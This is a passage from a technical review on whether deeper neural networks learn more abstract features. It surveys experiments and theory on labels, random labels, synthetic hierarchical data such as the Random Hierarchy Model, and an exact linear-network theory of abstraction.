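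*Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks* (Urbach and Schneidman, 2025) compares more closely matched networks. These were small networks of the same design that were untrained, trained without labels or trained with labels. Each had three hidden layers and received a fixed 10% of the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The networks trained without labels learned in groups of ten, with each network receiving different pixels of the same image. Each was trained to make its output similar to the others' for the same image and dissimilar for different images.

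In Urbach and Schneidman's experiment, a linear classifier identified the class from an untrained network's output about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training without labels raised accuracy by about 12%, close to the result with labels. The networks trained without labels confused cars with trucks more than with other things. Labels were therefore not essential for semantic information at the output. Urbach and Schneidman didn't measure the hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features were ordered.

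Networks trained without labels can still receive guidance. Many label-free methods require a network to treat two altered versions of a photograph as the same, which in effect trains it to ignore cropping or changes of colour. This directly favours features that don't depend on such details, and might have some of the same effect as labels in a classifier.

### Random labels

Random labels remove this guidance but keep everything else about ordinary classification. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave every training image a random label. They did not use altered copies of images, because they considered these a weak form of supervision. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, but Maennel and colleagues found that early layers still learn something useful about images.

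They proved part of this for the first layer. The principal components of a dataset are the perpendicular directions along which it varies independently, ordered by how much it varies. In small patches of photographs, for example, overall brightness usually varies most. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. In the simplest case, where the data vary by a different amount along each component, it goes roughly like this:

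1. Describe each input by its position along the principal components, and write w_i for a neuron's weight on component i.
2. Reverse the sign of component i in every input. The data are statistically the same as before, and the random labels have no connection with the inputs that the reversal could disturb.
3. Training must therefore be just as likely to produce a neuron with weight −w_i as one with weight w_i, whatever its other weights are.
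4. So the average of w_i × w_j equals the average of −w_i × w_j, for any other component j. This is possible only if the average is zero.

The weights on different components are therefore uncorrelated, so the first layer's weights vary along the same principal directions as the data. Photographs don't follow a bell curve, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 the alignment held closely with both random and real labels. In this case, the first layer's structure comes from the data, and one layer is enough to produce it.

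Maennel and colleagues extended the idea to deeper layers by experiment. They calculated a layer's starting weights from the principal components of its inputs instead of training on random labels, passed the images through that layer, and did the same for the next layer. They then trained the network on real labels. The table gives accuracies after 1,000 training steps for a network with three convolutional layers.

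| Convolutional layers set in this way | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% |
| First | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 68% | 56% |

With all three layers set like this, the network did as well as one whose three layers came from training on random labels. Training on random labels therefore seems mostly to adapt these layers to how their inputs vary. This helps the network fit the training images faster but barely improves its accuracy on new ones.

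The later layers of VGG16 behaved differently. In some settings, training on random labels made the network slower to learn a new task. Maennel and colleagues traced this to neurons that had become too specialised. When the network was switched to new images, many neurons stopped responding, especially in the later layers, and some never recovered. The problem was smaller in wider networks, which had spare neurons.

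Training on random labels thus produces general features in early layers and specialised ones in late layers, but the features do not become more abstract with depth. A late neuron that helps to memorise particular photographs depends more on their details than an early neuron does. Training with real labels or label-free objectives, by contrast, rewards a network for treating different photographs alike.

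Features can therefore be ordered by layer without labels, and DINOv2 suggests that general categories can also appear in the late layers without them. The training objective has the most effect near the top. Late layers represent objects after training with scene labels, textures after training to restore colour, and pixels again in Image GPT, and they memorise examples when the labels are random. GCFF's coarse labels could have shaped its third layer in the same way. However, none of these studies trained one network on the same images with and without labels and then measured abstraction in every layer. They also did not vary the number of layers while keeping width and the rest of the architecture fixed, so they provide more evidence about labels than about depth.

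### Complex features and important features

The standard account has a further implication, that a classifier works its way up to the features that matter most for its decision. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, tested this on ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet with labels. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer and asked how early in the network each one was available. Their measure of complexity is:

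K = 1 − (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n) / n

Here I_l is how much information about the feature a linear readout can obtain from layer l. If I_l is 0.9 at each of four layers, K is 0.1 and the feature is simple. If I_l is 0 at the first three layers and 0.8 at the last, K is 0.8.

The simple features included colours such as those of grass and sky, lines, and watermarks. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. K does not measure abstraction, because a detector for whiskers is quite concrete. K is defined by how late a feature becomes available, so citing it as evidence that late features are more complex would be circular. Fel and colleagues add a list of which features need many layers, and a comparison of complexity with importance.

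They measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the class scores. After one pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, complex features tended to matter less, and simple ones dominated the network's decisions. Simple features reach the penultimate layer through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, letting information pass almost unchanged. A feature found in a late layer may therefore have been computed in an earlier one.

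During training, the average complexity of the features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell as the network made those features available in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with the most useful material settling at the bottom. They caution that the complexity measure assumes each layer makes features as easy as possible to read out linearly, which is clearly untrue early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore be a change in how the network stores features.

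ResNet50's late layers add features that early layers lack, but its decision relies more on features that were available well before the last layer. A feature's importance to the decision therefore doesn't rise steadily with depth. Nor is a feature's layer a fixed sign of its place in a hierarchy, since the same feature may be available only in a late layer at one point in training and in an earlier layer at another.

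Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, found a similar movement in a small 12-layer vision transformer. They trained it with labels for 300 passes through ImageNet and used sparse autoencoders to locate features in each layer at many points in training. Features moved mainly towards earlier layers, mostly early in training. Where the movement was strongest, they moved 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of the features found in any one layer at any one point in training moved deeper.

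At the same time, a larger share of the features they classified became specific to a single class, rising from 70 of 825 active features after one pass to 461 of 1,406 at the end. The number of features for a group of related classes rose from zero to 42. A feature's type had no clear connection to its movement. Järve and colleagues did not measure importance, so their results support the shift towards earlier layers but do not show whether the most useful features lead it. They also studied only training with labels, and nobody has yet reported whether features in a label-free network like DINOv2 move in the same direction.

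## Synthetic data with a built-in hierarchy

Photographs make it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of the data, because nobody knows exactly what hierarchy a photograph contains or can remove it to see what changes. With synthetic data, researchers know the hierarchy and can remove it. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of classification tasks whose inputs follow a hierarchy of known rules. They trained networks of different depths on these tasks, then changed the rules and the kind of training.

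### A dataset of sixteen inputs

The model generates each input by starting with a class, replacing it with a group of high-level features, and replacing each of those with a group of lower-level features, until it reaches the features that make up the input. Each class or feature can be replaced by any of several groups, called synonyms, and the model picks one at random.

A small version could have two classes (dog and cat), three high-level features (X, Y and Z) and three low-level features (a, b and c).

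| Class or feature | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| dog | XY or YZ |
| cat | YX or ZZ |
| X | ab or ca |
| Y | bb or ac |
| Z | ba or cc |

To make a dog, the model might pick XY, then ab for X and ac for Y, which gives the input "abac". These rules allow 16 inputs, eight for each class. Since ab and ca both stand for X, replacing one with the other never changes the class, so "caac" is also a dog. Inputs that look alike can belong to different classes. For example, changing the last letter of "accc", a dog, gives "acca", a cat.

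The network receives only the letters and the class, not the high-level features X, Y and Z. Each group of letters stands for only one high-level feature, so the letters always determine these features. A single letter isn't enough to identify one, because an "a" at the start could belong to ab (X) or ac (Y).

This hierarchy is compositional. A neuron that detects X has to respond to either "a then b" or "c then a", so it is more abstract than a detector for only one of those pairs.

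### Two laws for the number of examples

Six quantities describe a task:

- n_c is the number of classes (2 in the tiny dataset).
- L is the number of levels of rules (2).
- s is the number of features in a group (2).
- m is the number of synonyms for each class or feature (2).
- v is the number of different features at each level (3).
- d is the length of the input, which equals s^L (4).

The whole dataset contains n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)) inputs, because there are m possible groups for the class and for each feature above the lowest level. The tiny dataset has 2 × 2³ = 16 inputs.

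Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules at random, trained networks on some of the inputs and tested them on others. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about

P* = n_c m^L

examples to bring their error below a tenth of what guessing would give. Two-layer networks had an easier target, 70% of the error from guessing, but needed a number of examples proportional to the whole dataset. The table shows how the two quantities grow with s = 2 and n_c = m = v = 8.

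| Levels (L) | Input length (d) | Examples for a deep network (P*) | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 280 trillion |

With each new level, the deep network needs eight times as many training examples, but the size of the dataset is squared. Cagnetta and colleagues tested two-layer networks only with L = s = 2, so the scaling law for those networks is an extrapolation for taller hierarchies.

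Width doesn't explain the difference, because the networks were wide enough that widening them further didn't improve accuracy. The convolutional design doesn't fully explain it either. Its filters matched the groups in the data, but deep fully connected networks, which have no such built-in grouping, followed the same law with an extra factor of about s^L. Six-layer fully connected networks did about as well as ones whose depth matched the hierarchy. So depth helped up to a point set by the data, and more layers beyond that made little difference.

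### How counting reveals synonyms

A network can use the class labels to find the synonyms, even though the labels don't identify them. The next table shows how often each pair of letters begins an example labeled dog or cat in the tiny dataset.

| First pair | Dogs | Cats | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 0 | X |
| ca | 2 | 0 | X |
| bb | 2 | 2 | Y |
| ac | 2 | 2 | Y |
| ba | 0 | 2 | Z |
| cc | 0 | 2 | Z |

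Two pairs have identical counts exactly when they are synonyms, so this table alone is enough to sort the six pairs into three groups by meaning.

With a limited training set the counts are noisy. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples make the pattern detectable, roughly as follows:

1. For a given class, L choices among m options determine which group appears at a given place. These m^L combinations are spread over mv different groups, so each group gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. Because the rules are random, the true number differs from this average by a fraction of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). This is the signal.
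2. Of P training examples, about P/(n_c m v) have a given class and a given group at that place. Chance in sampling changes this count by a fraction of about 1/√(P/(n_c m v)). This is the noise.
3. The two are equal when P = n_c m^L.

With three levels, s = 2, and all the other parameters equal to eight, the signal is 1/√8, or about 0.35. The noise is 1 with 512 examples and falls to 0.35 with 4,096.

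This calculation predicts how many examples a deep network needs without referring to the network. It also suggests that depth lets a network repeat the same process at each level of the hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a two-layer network given just one group can learn to treat synonyms alike in a single training step, so one level doesn't require a deep network. But once a layer has replaced each group with its meaning, the input is shorter by a factor of s, and a deep network can repeat the process in its next layer, which a two-layer network lacks.

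The labels determine which differences between inputs the network preserves. If the label for the same 16 inputs recorded only whether the first high-level feature was Z, the pairs ab, ca, bb and ac would always have the same label, and training would not push the network to distinguish X from Y in that position.

### Synonymic sensitivity

To see whether trained networks really merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues defined synonymic sensitivity:

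S_(k,l) = average of |f_k(x) − f_k(x′)|² / average of |f_k(x) − f_k(y)|²

Here f_k(x) is the activity of layer k on input x, x′ is the same input with all its level-*l* groups (level 1 is the lowest) randomly exchanged for synonyms, and y is an unrelated input. A value of 0 means that exchanging synonyms does not change the layer's activity, and a value near 1 means that it changes the activity as much as switching to an unrelated input does.

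This is a good measure of abstraction for these tasks because it tests whether a layer discards a specific kind of detail. The denominator also prevents a layer from scoring well merely by responding to all inputs in almost the same way.

In a four-layer convolutional network trained on a three-level hierarchy, the sensitivities fell as the training set grew. Layer 2 became insensitive to exchanges of level-1 synonyms, and layer 3 to exchanges at levels 1 and 2. In general, insensitivity to level *l* began at layer *l* + 1. The first layer usually can't become insensitive to synonym exchanges, because with this many synonyms no weighted sum gives the same result for all of them.

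Cagnetta and colleagues measured abstraction instead of judging it from examples, and found that later layers were more abstract than earlier ones. All the layers became insensitive to synonyms at about the same training set size, close to P*. A network trained on far fewer examples has the same layers but stays sensitive to synonyms. The extra abstraction of the later layers thus depends on what the network has learned as well as on their depth.

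### Removing one cause at a time

Two further experiments kept the depth of the network and the hierarchy in the data but removed something else.

The more important experiment for the depth-alone claim put networks in the lazy regime, in which the hidden layers barely change during training. A lazy network mostly learns how to combine the features that its random starting weights provide. Cagnetta and colleagues gave lazy networks the right number of layers and filters that matched the groups in the data. With small training sets, these networks did as well as ordinary ones, since both could use local correlations with the label. But the lazy networks' error did not approach zero even when the training set contained nearly every possible input.

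The other experiment removed the correlations by using rules under which every group was equally common in every class, so counts like those in the table above would not help to predict the class. The simplest case is parity, where the class depends on whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. Knowing only part of the string doesn't help to predict the class. On such data, deep convolutional networks with matching filters still performed close to chance after training on more than 90% of all the inputs, especially when v was above two.

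| Network and data | Enough layers | Hidden layers learn | Groups correlate with label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, ordinary rules | yes | yes | yes | learns from about n_c m^L examples |
| Two-layer network, ordinary rules | no | yes | yes | needs a fixed share of the whole dataset |
| Lazy deep network, ordinary rules | yes | no | yes | keeps making errors |
| Deep network, no correlations | yes | yes | no | close to guessing |

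Depth alone was therefore not enough, even with an ideal architecture and perfectly hierarchical data. Depth helped when the hidden layers could learn and the data gave them a detectable signal. The lazy experiment used only a two-level hierarchy, which leaves some doubt about taller ones, but a network that can't learn two levels is unlikely to do better with three.

### Training one layer at a time

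The laws for the Random Hierarchy Model came from experiments and approximate arguments. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the law for deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that, under mild conditions on the rules, a sufficiently wide convolutional network with L layers can learn the task from roughly m^L examples. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples remains a conjecture.

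In the proof, the layers train one after another, and the only labels are the classes. Ren and colleagues give three conditions under which this should work for hierarchical data:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts of the input.
- The signal that a lower layer receives from the label is clean, so that the layer doesn't fit patterns that only higher layers should handle.
- Fitting that signal gives the layer features that later layers can reuse.

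They describe these as sufficient, not necessary.

GCFF also trains each layer on its own objective with class labels, so the result makes it more plausible that such training could build a hierarchy without passing an error signal back through the layers. But the proof relies on a hierarchy in the data and on filters that match it. It also covers a different training objective, so it doesn't show whether GCFF meets the three conditions.

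### Structure in the labels instead of the inputs

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the inputs themselves are hierarchical. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, instead used unstructured inputs, each a list of d independent random numbers, and put the hierarchy into the rule that assigns the labels.

In the main example, the rule computes √d weighted sums of the input. It applies a degree-three polynomial to each sum, adds the results to get a single number h, and outputs tanh(h), a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1. The table gives the approximate number of examples that different methods need, without constant factors.

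| Method | What it learns | Examples needed | With d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | enough to beat guessing | d² | 100 million |
| Two-layer network | a degree-three approximation | d^1.5 | 1 million |
| Two-layer network | the next better approximation | d³ | 1 trillion |
| Three-layer network | the whole rule | d^1.5 | 1 million |

Both networks use their first layer to find the √d weighted sums, which reduces the problem from 10,000 numbers to 100. The three-layer network can then use its second layer to compute h, so its last layer only has to learn a function of one number.

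Dandi and colleagues proved a version of this for three-layer networks trained one layer at a time, under several technical restrictions. In simulations, networks with all layers trained together seemed to learn by the same mechanism. Dandi and colleagues also describe rules the theorem doesn't cover, such as one where the label is the sign of a product of three hidden numbers. This is a form of parity, so no single hidden number correlates with the label.

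Depth can therefore help even when the inputs are not hierarchical, provided that the labels depend on the inputs in a hierarchical way. This matters for GCFF because its coarse labels could supply structure that its inputs lack.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) goes further by assuming labels for every level of the hierarchy. Simple labels depend directly on the input, and more complex labels depend on simpler ones. For an image, they might run from "this pixel is red" to "curved line" to "leaf". Daniely proved that very deep networks with residual connections can learn such hierarchies efficiently when trained layer by layer, even if nobody specifies which labels belong to which level.

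These networks may need many layers for each level of the hierarchy. Once a layer predicts a label correctly, the following layers make the prediction more confident, until it is reliable enough to be used to predict more complex labels. So even a network that has learned the hierarchy perfectly may not have exactly one layer for each level.

Daniely calls the supervision in this proof "extremely strong", because each training example carries all the labels that apply to it. A photograph in an ordinary dataset might be labeled "dog" but not also "animal", "fur" and "curved line". The proof shows that a deep network can use a hierarchy of labels, but it provides little evidence that a hierarchy would emerge without supervision.

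### When each layer has something to find

A more general account of when depth helps comes from Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi) is a simplified procedure that stands in for the early training of a deep network whose weights start out very small. Each layer does the following:

1. It takes the features z from the previous layer and calculates the average of y z zᵀ over the training examples, where y is the label. This is a table with one entry for each pair of features, which measures how strongly their product correlates with the label.
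2. It finds the combinations of features that stand out most in this table (the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero) and discards the rest.
3. It passes the selected combinations through random weights and a non-linear function to create many new features for the next layer.

Suppose z_1, z_2 and z_3 are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the label y is z_1 z_2, neither z_1 nor z_2 alone correlates with it, but the average of y z_1 z_2 is 1. The procedure finds the combinations z_1 + z_2 and z_1 − z_2, from which the next layer can calculate the label. If the label is z_1 z_2 z_3, every entry in the table is zero on average, so the first layer has nothing to select, and adding more layers doesn't help.

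Dandi and colleagues conclude that a deep network benefits when each layer's features make the next useful features detectable through simple correlations, but "does not benefit from arbitrary compositions". In a synthetic task with two levels of hidden features, their procedure learned from about d^2.5 examples, whereas a method with fixed features would need at least d^4 to beat guessing.

This agrees with the experiment that removed correlations from the Random Hierarchy Model. It also explains how a rule can be easy for a deep network to represent but very hard for it to learn. But Neural LoFi is an approximation that relies on labels and considers only pairs of features. Ordinary training over many steps can find some patterns that it misses.

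### Learning the hierarchy without labels

Labels may not be essential if different parts of the input help predict each other. In the tiny dataset, whether the first pair is ab or ca, the second is equally likely to be bb or ac. Training a network to predict the second pair from the first therefore encourages it to treat ab and ca alike, even without class labels.

Cagnetta and colleagues pointed out that the inputs contain the hierarchy even without the labels, and proposed using the model to study label-free training. Later theoretical work includes *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025), on models that learn to remove noise from data, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), on networks that learn from natural language.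 Dandi and colleagues cite both among studies in which compositional structure leads networks to recover features in sequence and lets deeper networks learn from fewer examples.

If labels are unnecessary, the data's structure becomes a more important explanation, because the relations between parts of the input have to provide the signal that labels otherwise would.

### Is real data a tree?

Real data is much messier than data from the Random Hierarchy Model. In the model, each group has only one meaning, synonyms are all equally common, and every feature has a fixed place. In real data, a word such as "bank" has several meanings, and a dog's ear can be almost anywhere in a photograph. Trained image networks don't progress neatly from parts to wholes either. In the AlexNet that learned to recognise scenes, detectors for parts did not come before detectors for objects.

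Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, addressed the problem of fixed positions by adding blank spaces to the model. ("Sparse" here describes the data, not how many neurons are active.) With one blank for each letter, the pair ab could appear as "a_b_", "a__b", "_ab_" or "_a_b". These small shifts leave the class unchanged, just as a dog in an image is still a dog if its ear moves slightly.

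Deep networks could still learn these tasks. With s_0 blanks for each feature, a convolutional network needed a number of examples roughly proportional to (s_0 + 1)² n_c m^L. For networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position, the number grew as (s_0 + 1)^L. In a five-level hierarchy with one blank per feature, the blanks multiply the number of examples needed by 4 for the convolutional network and by 32 for the networks with separate weights.

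The networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same training set size. This could explain an earlier finding that networks whose output changes less when a real photograph is slightly deformed also tend to classify more accurately. The sparse model is still a tree, though, with equally common synonyms and no ambiguous groups.

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared their law's predictions with results on real images. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. The law then predicts that a deep network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence, because they chose reasonable numbers of levels and synonyms instead of measuring them, and the predicted range is very wide.

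Neural LoFi offers a better test because it can run on photographs without assuming a tree. Dandi and colleagues used it to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. It was more accurate than methods with fixed random features, and with few images it matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent. They also predicted how many images it would need to detect each feature. As they increased the sample size, the match with features found using 60,000 images improved sharply near the predicted numbers.

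In the convolutional version, one feature looked like a general edge detector in the first layer, and after further layers it responded only to more structured patterns. The researchers judged this by looking at example images, so the result is stronger evidence that the feature became more selective than that it became more abstract. But the experiments show that real photographs contain simple correlations with the label that successive layers can use.

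Daniely responds to the objection by arguing that people can explain complex concepts in terms of simpler ones, such as by pointing out the wheels and windows of a car. He models a teacher's brain as a layered circuit and assumes that the teacher supplies many labels, each reflecting a random selection of the circuit's neurons. With enough of these labels, the task has a hierarchy that a deep network can learn. This argument is about how people might label data, and Daniely leaves it to future work to test whether real datasets with many labels have such a hierarchy.

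## An exact theory of how depth affects abstraction in linear networks

Linear networks, which leave out the ReLU, are much easier to solve exactly than the ReLU networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could, so depth can make its features more abstract only by changing how it trains. A theory published in July 2026 describes this effect exactly for a very small world with two concepts, shape and colour.

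### A cosine as a measure of abstraction

Every item in this world is a square or a circle, and is red or blue. Subtracting a layer's average activity for red circles from its average for red squares gives the direction in which the activity moves when a red circle becomes a red square. The same subtraction for blue items gives a second direction. The theory defines abstraction, α, as the cosine similarity between the two directions. If α is 1, a change of shape moves the activity in the same direction whatever the colour. If α is negative, the two directions partly oppose each other. A layer with an α of 1 can still represent colour well, so α differs from synonymic sensitivity, which measures whether a layer has discarded a detail.

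The cosine has a practical meaning. Suppose someone trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell squares from circles using only red items, and then tries it on blue ones. If the items are spread along the probe's direction in a bell curve, the share of errors on blue items is roughly

error = Φ(−αd / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is four times σ, the probe makes 2% errors when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0. At −0.5 it is wrong 84% of the time, because it has the shapes the wrong way round. (The calculation recentres the blue items on their own midpoint. A probe without that help could do worse.)

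### The noise ratio

Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any set of four average activities can then be written as

r(s, c) = r_0 + s r_S + c r_C + sc r_SC

The vector r_S is the effect of shape, r_C is the effect of colour, and r_SC is an interaction, which has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for the other two kinds. The shape direction is 2(r_S + r_SC) for red items and 2(r_S − r_SC) for blue ones, so the interaction is what makes them differ. The noise ratio ν compares its squared length with that of the shape effect:

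ν = |r_SC|² / |r_S|²

If r_S and r_SC are at right angles, α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For example, if r_S is (1, 0) and r_SC is (0, 0.5), the shape directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them is 0.6. The formula gives the same value, since ν is 0.25 and 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The name "noise" is slightly misleading, because the interaction need not be random.

The inputs have a noise ratio, ν_x, and so do the targets, ν_y. The theory gives the noise ratio that a single hidden layer ends up with, roughly as follows:

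1. Training strengthens the shape effect and the interaction separately. The speed for each depends on its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets.
2. While the weights are small, both grow exponentially, at rates proportional to those products.
3. Later the growth slows, and the squared length of each becomes proportional to the square root of its product multiplied by the training time.
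4. The time cancels when one is divided by the other, so the layer's noise ratio approaches √(ν_x ν_y).

The final abstraction is therefore

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

With ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.1, the inputs have an abstraction of 0.33 and the targets 0.82. The square root of ν_xν_y is 0.224, so the hidden layer ends at an abstraction of 0.776/1.224, or 0.63. If the targets contain no interaction, the formula gives an abstraction of 1 with just one hidden layer, however noisy the inputs are.

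Step 2 implies that if ν_x ν_y is less than 1, the shape effect at first outgrows the interaction exponentially, so abstraction can rise well above its final value before falling back. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer the network stays near it. With very large starting weights, which put the network in the lazy regime, the overshoot disappears. The final value is the same either way, but a network with small starting weights may still look perfectly abstract when training stops.

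### Adding hidden layers

With L hidden layers, the final abstraction α_l of layer *l* satisfies

arctanh α_l = (1 − l/(L + 1)) arctanh α_x + (l/(L + 1)) arctanh α_y

where α_x and α_y are the abstraction of the inputs and the targets. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. Since arctanh α equals half the logarithm of 1/ν, the formula simply means that ν changes by the same factor at every step from the inputs to the targets.

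The table shows the result for four hidden layers. In the left two columns, ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.1, as before. In the right two, the values are swapped, so the targets are less abstract than the inputs.

| | ν | α | ν (exchanged) | α (exchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Layer 1 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Layer 2 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Layer 3 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
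| Layer 4 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Targets | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Changing the number of layers changes the abstraction of the last one:

| Hidden layers | Last layer, more abstract targets | Last layer, less abstract targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

In this theory, depth increases the influence of the targets on the last hidden layer, so it makes that layer more abstract only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets are less abstract, depth makes the layer less abstract, and if the targets and inputs are equally abstract, depth makes no difference. At the end of training, the layer is never more abstract than both the inputs and the targets.

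Whether depth helps can then depend on how people write the labels, even if the items and the network are the same. Suppose the target for each item is two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. The targets contain no interaction, so their abstraction is 1. Now suppose instead that each of the four kinds of item has its own label and its own output, as in most image classifiers. The change from "red circle" to "red square" involves different outputs from the change from "blue circle" to "blue square", so the two directions are at right angles and the targets' abstraction is 0. With these labels and ν_x = 0.5, the last hidden layer's abstraction ends at 0.17 if there is one hidden layer and at 0.07 if there are four, both below the inputs' 0.33.

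*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern during the training of a bag-of-words model on 800 examples built from words for colours and shapes. The examples were divided into eight classes with one label each, and the labels did not indicate which classes shared a colour or shape. Early in training, the model still arranged the classes by how many attributes they shared, but later the labels determined the arrangement. The same thing happened when the classifier's weights were fixed in advance. The experiment did not measure the cosine α, but the early rise and later loss of shared structure resemble the overshoot in the linear theory.

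Every layer of Tang and colleagues' network has its own objective, so there is no single set of targets at the output and the formula does not apply directly. But it still suggests comparing how abstract GCFF's coarse labels and CLIP's embeddings are before attributing the difference to the three layers.

### What the assumptions cost

The exact formulas need several simplifications beyond leaving out the ReLU.

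- Two concepts. Shape and colour each have two values, and neither is a part or a kind of the other. The theory therefore covers abstraction across layers but has nothing to do with composition or taxonomy.
- Symmetry. Exchanging red with blue, or squares with circles, must leave all the similarities between items unchanged, and the four kinds must be equally common. This is why a single ratio can describe the inputs. Real concepts are rarely so tidy: red objects might vary more than blue ones, for example.
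- Balanced layers. For each effect, every layer must multiply its strength by the same factor. This produces the even steps in the table, and without it one layer could do most of the work while the others did little. If the layers start balanced, they stay balanced. If they don't, the differences between their squared factors remain constant, so the imbalance should matter less as the factors grow.
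- Optimal readout. The theory assumes that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer, whereas ordinary training has to learn both together. In simulations with 12 random seeds, the two procedures differed mainly at the beginning, when abstraction peaked with the optimal readout, and came close together later. The final values are thus safer than the predicted overshoot.

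The formulas for depth also describe the level of abstraction that a network approaches with unlimited training. As the overshoot shows, the network can spend a long time at a different level.

### Varying depth in image networks

To test the predictions outside this setting, the researchers trained small ResNets on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated images of an object in a room. They used only images of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied. The networks had 2, 4, 6 or 8 residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers with a residual connection), all 32 channels wide, and the researchers used 20 random seeds for each depth. After training, abstraction in the last block increased with the number of blocks, and within the eight-block networks it increased from block to block.

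This experiment comes closer than most to isolating depth, because the images, the targets, the width and the training procedure stayed the same. But the region of the image that each neuron received also grew with depth. If the filters moved one pixel at a time, that region was 11 pixels wide after two blocks and 35 pixels wide after eight, in an image 64 pixels wide. A larger region presumably makes it easier to tell a cube from a sphere. Fully connected networks, in which every neuron can draw on the whole image, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of region size.

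The ResNet experiments also covered only targets for which the theory predicts that added depth makes features more abstract. The depth experiment used ν_y = 0.25, which gives the targets an abstraction of 0.6, and the other image experiments used even more abstract targets. A ResNet whose features became less abstract with added depth, because of its targets, would be much stronger evidence for the theory than another one whose features became more abstract.

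In a separate experiment on two-block ResNets, the variance of the starting weights ranged over a factor of a thousand. The highest abstraction reached during training was lower when this variance was larger, as the theory predicts.

DINOv3, a large vision transformer, showed a similar ordering on the same kind of images, with shape abstraction increasing over its 24 layers. The comparison was between layers of one trained network, so it is weaker evidence about depth. DINOv3 was also trained without labels, so it is unclear what would count as its targets for shape and colour.

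The researchers found the same trend in macaque monkeys when they compared recordings from V4, a middle area of the visual pathway, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. Boats, tables, fruits and animals replaced the four coloured shapes, and the two concepts were whether a thing is natural and whether it has limbs (table legs count). Using 88 recording sites from each area, the cosine was about 0.68 higher in IT for both concepts. A probe for limbs trained in one context and tested in the other was right 60% of the time in IT but only 37% in V4. For naturalness, the figures were 66% and 39%. The V4 results are worse than guessing, so the directions there partly opposed each other. The gap between the areas is large, but they differ in far more than their distance from the eye, and the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

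### What non-linear functions change

The theory also covers very wide networks with one non-linear hidden layer. It compares the neurons' totals before the activation function with their activations after it. For ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero) and the S-shaped function erf, the activations are usually less abstract than the totals at the same moment, and never more.

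The loss can be large. If shape and colour have equally strong effects on the totals and do not interact, α is 1 before ReLU and, by the theory's formula, about 0.47 after it. ReLU sets some neurons to zero for red items and others for blue items, so changing the shape no longer affects the same set of neurons for both colours.

This is compatible with the classical argument that abstract features need non-linear layers, because that argument concerns making new concepts available rather than strengthening existing ones. In a linear network, training can increase abstraction only by strengthening a shape effect that is already present in the inputs. If the inputs have no such effect, because shape shows up only in combination with colour, no number of linear layers can extract it. A non-linear layer can make a new concept available, but it then represents the concepts it already has somewhat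 less consistently.

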